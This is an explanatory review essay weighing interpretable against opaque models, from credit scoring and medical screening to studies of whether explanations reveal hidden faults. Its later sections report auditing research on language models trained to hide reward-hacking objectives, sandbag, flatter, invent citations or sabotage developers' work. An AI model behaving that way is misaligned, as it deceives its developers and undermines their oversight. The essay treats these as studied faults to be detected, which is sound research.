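The additive risk model sorts the features into groups, such as late payments, gives each group its own small score, and combines the scores in another small model. Smaller models also did well. A decision tree with seven leaves was about 72% accurate, and an additive model with 11 features and no pair terms was 72.3% accurate.

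The models relied on different information, an example of the Rashomon effect. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time across applicants and measured how much the loss increased. Scrambling an external estimate of the applicant's risk raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive risk model's by only 1%. Logistic regression depended most on the share of available credit that applicants were using (a 23% increase), and the additive risk model depended most on the number of recent credit enquiries (an 8% increase).

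The additive risk model's lead of 1.5 points over the boosted trees is smaller than the spread of either model's scores, so the table does not show that it is better. The table does make a large advantage for the opaque models unlikely, but a small one is harder to rule out from these averages. Comparing the models on each portion separately would help, because an unusually difficult portion lowers every model's score.

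Rudin recounts a similar but much earlier finding at FICO. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores there, replied to Breiman's 2001 essay with results from the company's data. All the models he fitted with between 27 and 36 features performed equally well on test data, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. She suggests that Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models available to him were linear equations and CART trees. Both examples come from one company's credit data, so they cannot show whether she or Breiman is right about other fields.

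### Comparisons across many data sets

The broadest evidence comes from *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a review of 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 data sets. Where a paper had tried several versions, the reviewers used the best of each kind. Neither kind was consistently better. The networks tended to do better on larger data sets and those with more features, which fits the mathematics of noise, but their advantage had narrowed over time.

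Most of the neural networks in the review were basic and fully connected. Boosted trees generally predict better than neural networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, so Doohan and colleagues did not test additive models against their strongest usual competitor. But many of the additive models were also at a disadvantage, because analysts often leave out interactions. Selbæk and Hammer's additive models also had no pairwise interactions, and averaged an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.917 for opaque models.

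Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They tested seven additive models and seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They searched extensively for good settings and did 68,500 training runs in all. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data, which counts against the view that an accurate model must be opaque. Opaque models could still be somewhat better on particular data sets, and a bank needs to know by how much on data like its own.

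*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data sets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. But all 16 methods it compares count as interpretable, so it cannot show how their accuracy compares with that of opaque models. It does show how much accuracy varies among interpretable models. For numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) ranked first and linear models were near the bottom. EBMs also stayed among the best when the researchers tested the models on a range of outcomes missing from the training data. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs were slightly ahead and most of the others were hard to tell apart. An analyst who compared a neural network only with a linear model could therefore greatly overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

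Rudin explains Breiman's trade-off by arguing that trees looked inaccurate because CART could not find the good ones. One result in this comparison does not fit that explanation well. Ordinary trees, grown one test at a time, were slightly more accurate than those from GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree. GOSDT's trees were much smaller but took about 100 times as long to train. Better algorithms clearly help find smaller trees, but they did not make the trees more accurate on these data sets.

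A comparison that uses many data sets may also provide much less evidence than their number suggests. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. It removed duplicates, very small data sets, data with quality or licence problems, and tasks that nobody would use a tabular model for. Different benchmarks sometimes used the same name for data with different features, or even different outcomes to predict. To support their statement that methods rarely differ much on tabular data, Rudin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 196 data sets, only 13 of which met the TabArena criteria. The rejected data sets do not necessarily favour either side.

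### Screening for heart attacks

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to the decision a hospital would face. The team used answers from 442,067 people in a national American health survey to identify the 5.7% who reported ever having had a heart attack. They compared an EBM with nine other models, including boosted trees, a neural network and two tabular foundation models. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance on many tables, so they can make predictions from a new table without further training. Before testing, the team decided that the EBM would count as no worse than another model if its AUC was lower by less than 0.005.

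Published models of this kind typically report an AUC of about 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suspected that two features were giving the answer away. One was whether a doctor had already diagnosed angina or coronary heart disease, and the other was whether the person had had a chest scan. Both can be consequences of a heart attack. The team therefore trained every model on several sets of features:

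| Features | EBM | Best opaque model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Without the two leaked features | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.841 |
| Also without previous strokes | 0.835 | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| Only 15 that people can report without a clinician | 0.823 | 0.822 | 0.819 |

Removing the two leaked features lowered the AUC of each of the ten models by about 0.05, which is about 50 times the gap between the EBM and the best opaque model. The EBM was within the margin of every competitor on every set of features. At a threshold chosen for screening, it identified 84.8% of the people who had had a heart attack, compared with 84.7% for XGBoost, a popular boosted ensemble, and both models correctly cleared 67.9% of the people who had not. When the team applied the same models, without retraining, to 430,755 people surveyed in 2023, the EBM's AUC was 0.840 and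 the best opaque model's was 0.841.

This is strong evidence that a hospital would lose almost no accuracy by using an EBM for this task. But the task is not a demanding test of Rudin's general claim. Logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model every time, so the data had little complicated structure for any method to find. The study also covers only past heart attacks that people survived and knew about, so it does not show how well the models would predict future ones.

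At the screening threshold, the EBM found 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs and was almost the same for XGBoost. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the EBM's gap to 4.3 points by deleting the curve for sex and the pair terms that involved sex. Some of the gap remained because other features carried some of the same information. They then edited these terms and added a constant to each sex's score, which together reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

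Adding a constant to women's scores has the same effect as lowering their threshold, which a developer can do with any model. Separate thresholds alone reduced the gap to 1.3 points for the EBM and 1.1 for XGBoost. The repair therefore did not require an interpretable model, although with one a reviewer can see exactly which curves an edit has changed. Both methods also widened the gap between the shares of flagged men and flagged women who had actually had a heart attack, from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

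The team also used the EBM to test post-hoc explanations, since its curves show exactly how much each feature matters overall. They used SHAP and LIME to rank the EBM's features by importance, then compared those rankings with the exact one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, SHAP scored 0.87 with 500 samples, and LIME never scored above about 0.63. A hospital that chose the best opaque model here would gain 0.001 in AUC but would have to rely on estimates like these to explain it.

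### Where opaque models lead

Erickson and colleagues built a public leaderboard, also called TabArena, on their 51 data sets. Its first version, from 2025, compared 16 models, including the EBM, and the leading methods were all opaque. Foundation models dominated on small data sets. With enough tuning, and with several versions of a network combined, the best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees. Systems that combined different kinds of model did best. The team had agreed on the range of settings to try with the developers of many of the models, including the EBM, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain why the EBM was not among the leading methods.

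The leaderboard ranks models by Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected chance that a model beats a rival is

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)),

where g is its lead in rating points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. But a model wins a comparison even if its score is only slightly better. In the heart attack study, a foundation model called TabICL beat the EBM by 0.001, which would count as a win on the leaderboard despite being well inside the margin. It also needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the EBM needed a tenth of a second. A high rating is therefore good evidence that a method usually predicts better, but it does not show whether the improvement is worth giving up a readable model.

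The evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy is clearer for images. The best single version of ProtoPNet, an interpretable bird classifier, was about two points less accurate than the best ordinary network. Rudin and colleagues cited ProtoPNet in 2021 among many interpretable designs for computer vision that they said do not sacrifice accuracy, even on the most challenging benchmarks. The ProtoPNet result fits Rudin's more recent distinction between noisy and non-noisy problems better than it fits that claim.

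Some image problems are noisy. One example is predicting breast cancer years ahead from mammograms, where Rudin's simpler model nearly matched an opaque one. So the kind of data alone does not determine how much accuracy an interpretable model loses.

Adding named concepts made Guide Labs' language models only slightly worse, but as with ProtoPNet, the small loss came from making just one stage readable. No one yet knows how much worse a language model would perform if all of it were readable.

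### A comparison that could settle the question

A useful comparison would begin by setting a margin, the largest loss of accuracy to accept in exchange for an interpretable model. The margin should depend on how much harm mistakes do. A lender that accepts a margin of one percentage point could make up to 100 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants. That may be reasonable if its staff can catch mistyped forms and misleading features by reading the model. A hospital screening for cancer might want a much narrower margin, and should set it in terms of missed cancers instead of overall accuracy.

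The margin determines how much test data the comparison needs. Suppose that two models are equally accurate in reality, and an analyst wants an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the interpretable one is worse by less than a margin m. The number of test cases must be at least about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²,

where d is the share of cases that exactly one of the models gets right. If d is 10% and m is one percentage point, the analyst needs about 6,200 cases. A margin of half a point requires about 24,700. With the lender's 400 test loans, the chance of success at a margin of one point is only about 16%. On a test set this small, the lack of a visible difference is weak evidence that the interpretable model is good enough.

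Both models should use only information that will be available when someone makes the decision. Otherwise the comparison may measure how well they use a leaked answer. The analyst should then freeze the models and test them on a later period, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did. Supporters of each kind of model should have the same opportunity to tune it, and the results should include the size of the difference on every data set as well as the number of data sets on which each model won.

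The comparison also needs problems on which complexity is known to help. If logistic regression already does as well as a boosted ensemble, almost any sensible interpretable model will too. For a harder test, researchers could select in advance noisy problems from medicine, lending and criminal justice on which opaque models had a clear advantage in earlier data. They could then measure, on new data, how much of that advantage an interpretable model under a fixed size limit can recover.

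## Which checks find faults nobody had pointed out?

Even a fair comparison of accuracy can miss a fault, because the test data may contain the same fault. A lender that suspects its ensemble misjudges self-employed applicants can test it on them without having to interpret the model. Finding a fault that nobody has suggested is harder. Supporters of every approach can cite such discoveries, but these do not show how many faults the approach missed.

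### The asthma rule

The best-known discovery comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues write in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

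A less accurate program, trained on the same data, produced readable rules. One was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors about it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for these patients but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

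A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had kept earlier asthmatic patients alive. An ordinary test set would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatics in it had also received that care, so a model scored better if it rated their risk as low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma column, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The project instead used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that the researchers could change.

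About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849), and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. They already knew about asthma, so their other findings are a better test of what reading a model can reveal. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and intensive treatment, but did not confirm it. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, which led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever recorded the data had entered every normal rate as zero.

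Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under normal care. Somebody therefore has to know how the hospital will use the predictions, as well as examine the model and the data.

The asthma case is good evidence for checking the effect of every feature, but weaker evidence that the model itself must be readable. An analyst with only the neural network could have computed its partial dependence on each of the 46 features, including asthma. But partial dependence averages over the network's predictions, so it could hide an effect that appears only in, say, young asthmatics with a low temperature. The additive model has the advantage here because its curves and pair terms are the whole model.

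That advantage shrinks as the model grows. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues built an additive model of hospital readmissions with 4,456 terms, which would take about 74 hours to read at one minute per term. They discussed only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients, so a dangerous term could easily have gone unnoticed.

A sparse model can also hide patterns in the data, as Chang and colleagues found for race and re-arrest. If a short pneumonia score left out asthma, nobody reading it would learn that past treatment had distorted the death rates, and the distortion could still affect the score through related features.

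### When the people using a model can see inside it

Caruana and colleagues were experts looking for problems. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied laypeople. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. Both groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

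The first experiment had 1,250 participants. As expected, those who saw a model with two visible weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and apartment prices typical of the United States, had the same result.

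In the third experiment, about 1,000 people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout, and tested this on another 800 people. Without a warning, those who could see the weights again did worse. When a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, both groups corrected the price about equally well.

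These results count against the idea that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. They are weaker evidence about review before deployment, because nobody asked the participants to look for faults in the model, and each had only a few minutes with one kind of model. The researchers' own work supports reading models in advance. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they write that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

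### Data scientists and six planted problems

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), gave professionals a task closer to a real review. They planted common problems in census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each explored the data and a trained model. Six were randomly assigned an additive model and five a boosted ensemble explained by SHAP. The models were about equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%).

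| Problem | What the researchers asked about | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaced the true age of 10% of high earners | Age and income | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | Employer and income | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns held the same information about education | Each column and income | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours fell into arbitrary bands | Hours and income | 3 of 11 |
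| The data were from 1994 | Whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | How to improve it | 8 of 11 |

On average, each person found 2.5 of the six problems. The last two questions nearly gave away the answer. For the four problems hidden in the columns, participants succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts (25%), even though the questions directed them to the right column and any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as a discovery. One participant saw the spike at age 38 in the additive model's curve and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

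Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those who saw the additive model read its graphs more accurately than others read the SHAP graphs, and reported less mental effort. For about half of each group, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw these nonsensical graphs had less confidence in the model, especially the additive one. But they were no less willing to deploy it, and few people in any group mentioned a specific suspicion about the data or the model.

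The survey supports Rudin's view that people understand an additive model better than an explanation of an opaque one. It also shows that people can understand a graph and still not question it. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which people misused or over-trusted such tools. Neither part of the 2020 study included a group that had only test results, so the study cannot show whether either tool was better than none.

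### Cues planted in images

Two experiments on post-hoc explanations tested for faults that the examiner had not been told about. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it was 97% accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone. Saliency maps correctly highlighted the background.

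The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With two of the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With the third kind, integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most testers said the maps for the model that relied on the background highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. Testers more readily rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

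Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands and knees as well as pictures of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. To confirm that a model had learned to use the cue, they measured

P(model predicts the class once the cue is added | it did not predict that class before).

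A model counted as faulty if this probability was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1. This step matters because a model trained on contaminated data might ignore the cue, in which case a correct explanation would not show it.

When the researchers looked at images with the tag, saliency maps of the faulty models usually highlighted it. But maps of sound models tended to highlight it too, so a highlighted tag did not prove a fault. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

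An examiner who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. On untagged hand X-rays, the gradient maps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.37, where 1 means identical. This is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the fault had changed the maps. The change does little to help an examiner who has only one model, because they have no sound version to compare it with and nothing in the maps points to a missing tag.

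*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It also compares explanations of models that do and do not rely on a cue. A measurable difference shows that the explanation contains information about the fault, but not that a person would recognise it.

The 2022 study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told only some participants about possible misleading cues. Each person saw saliency maps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, a measure of the classifier's dependence on named concepts (TCAV), or predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely".

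| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who had not been told about the cues, since a median of 3 is not a rejection. The table can also be read more favourably, because people who saw only predictions rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one, while saliency maps and named concepts each lowered the faulty model's rating by a point. That might lead a careful reviewer to investigate further, though it would not stop the model's release. The influential images did not help, because people who saw them were equally unsure about both models.

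### Teams searching for a hidden objective

Language models can have faults that are harder to describe than a tag on an X-ray, such as a goal the model conceals. In March 2025 Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published an auditing game, an experiment in which one group plants a fault and others try to find it without knowing what it is. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the planted fault. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores their answers and makes systematic mistakes. The researchers trained a chatbot to exploit these mistakes and hide that it was doing so. For example, if the reward model overrated answers with long lists, the chatbot would write long lists whether or not they helped.

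Four teams investigated the chatbot, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. This suggests that access matters, but one unsuccessful team is little evidence. The result also doesn't show how much looking inside the network helped compared with searching the training data, because the successful teams could do both.

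*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a second game, which used five models, some of which deliberately hid their abilities under certain conditions. Querying the models was not enough to identify the ones that did. A model that hides its abilities does badly on a test just as a weak model would, so the score alone cannot distinguish them.

Games with human teams are expensive, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. In July 2025 Bricken and colleagues replaced the people with AI agents that investigated the same chatbot, so researchers could repeat the game as often as they liked.

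### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models made from one open language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

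The examiner was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

Some of the tools make the model write outside its usual role. The agent can give it plain text to continue with no conversation around it, have it write the user's next message, or supply the first words of its answer. These worked much better when a second AI model produced a wide range of prompts for them:

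| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model's prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model's prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words, with a second model's prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated behavioural testing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Shifting the activations towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

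The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model argued against specific laws regulating AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No tool that used activations helped find this, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic.

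AuditBench is good evidence that an automated examiner can find planted faults without looking inside a model. It does not show that internal methods are worthless, because the agent often failed to use what they revealed. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. The agent also neglected behavioural evidence. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue plain text without a second model's help, it never did. A better agent might therefore change the ranking.

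How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool used to find it. Having the model continue plain text found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because those models tended to reproduce their training documents. On models trained on conversations, with the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who does not know which kind of planted behaviour a real fault would resemble cannot tell whether its own chance of finding the fault is closer to 80% or 22%.

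The scoring is also lenient for a release decision, because a developer with ten guesses and no answer key would have to investigate all ten. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

### Three saboteurs and two innocent models

An experiment at Anthropic did include sound models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files or breaking code. They mixed these with two versions that had no such training and ran a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit on all five. An AI program produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to review them.

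The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each of the others less than 50%. Someone guessing at random would get all five right once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if they knew there were three saboteurs. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, particularly as the researcher also found transcripts of clear sabotage.

The AI program's summary and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The program had given high scores to most of the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these made little difference to the average. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 transcripts out of 2,100 score 9 for misbehaviour and the rest score 3. The average is 3.06, almost the same as for a model with no sabotage. The researcher caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A developer that sees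 only average scores can therefore miss a fault that its own tests have recorded.

The sabotaging models were easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The experiment shows that the audit can catch a model like this, but does not show that it can catch one that recognises an audit and behaves well until it ends.

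### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Researchers plant faults so that they can calculate how often examiners find them. When faults arise naturally, researchers usually learn only about the ones that were found. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find that a classifier relied on the word "Posting", but nobody knows how many of the classifier's other faults LIME missed.

Planted faults may be too easy to find. A tag on every X-ray of one class is a stronger clue than most real data contain. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a language model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its internal activity, whereas a fault that develops throughout training may be more spread out. Planted faults can also be too hard to find, because a model may be trained not to confess them. Few natural faults are hidden in this way, and the asthma pattern, which was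 a natural fault, was visible to anyone who looked at the right term.

A more basic difference is that somebody had to think of every planted fault. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench are ones that safety researchers already worry about, so an AI examiner trained on their writing may guess them more easily than something new. Before the 1990s project, few people would have put "asthma patients survive because of better care" on a list of faults to plant. Finding planted faults is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement. A method that cannot find a strong planted cue is unlikely to find a subtle natural one, but a method that finds the planted cue may still miss the natural one.

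Researchers can learn something about missed natural faults by having two teams examine the same model separately. If the first team finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it finds about half of all faults, the total is about

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The teams have found 16 different faults between them, so about four remain. This estimate assumes every fault is equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, so more than four probably remain.

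### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the main approaches directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not ask people to look for faults, Adebayo and colleagues did not include a readable model, and the auditing games used language models, for which no fully readable alternative exists. Kaur and colleagues came closest, because they randomly assigned data scientists to either an additive model or an ensemble with explanations. But they had no group that used only tests, and only five or six people used each tool.

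Researchers could run a direct comparison with one set of hospital records and one set of planted faults. They would randomly assign each examiner to an additive model, an opaque model with explanations, or the same opaque model with test results alone. All the examiners would have equal time and the same test results, and none would know what the faults were. The researchers would first have to confirm, as Adebayo and colleagues did, that both models had learned each fault. Otherwise one group might fail to find a fault that its model did not have.

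The choice of faults could easily decide the outcome. A fault in a single term, such as asthma, favours the additive model, whose curves show it directly. A fault that appears only at another hospital favours testing, if the tests include patients from there. A fault in how the opaque model combines three features may have no counterpart in an additive model. That would be a real advantage of the simpler model, but the researchers should report it separately from how well people read the model. Some examiners should also receive models with no planted fault, since a group that rejects everything would otherwise appear to do best.

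Such an experiment would not have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d faults between two groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × s² / d²

examiners, where s is the standard deviation of the number of faults each person finds. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, s was 1.4. If it were the same here, detecting a difference of one fault would take about 31 people per group, or about 41 with a stricter threshold to allow for comparing three groups. With groups of five and six, the earlier study could reliably have detected only a difference of about 2.4 faults out of six.

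The examiners should include people who review models for a living, since a student and a hospital's safety officer may look for different things. Researchers could also include AI agents and run them many more times, but the results would not show what a human reviewer would notice. For language models, the experiment would have to leave out the first group and compare only tests, internal methods and a combination of the two.
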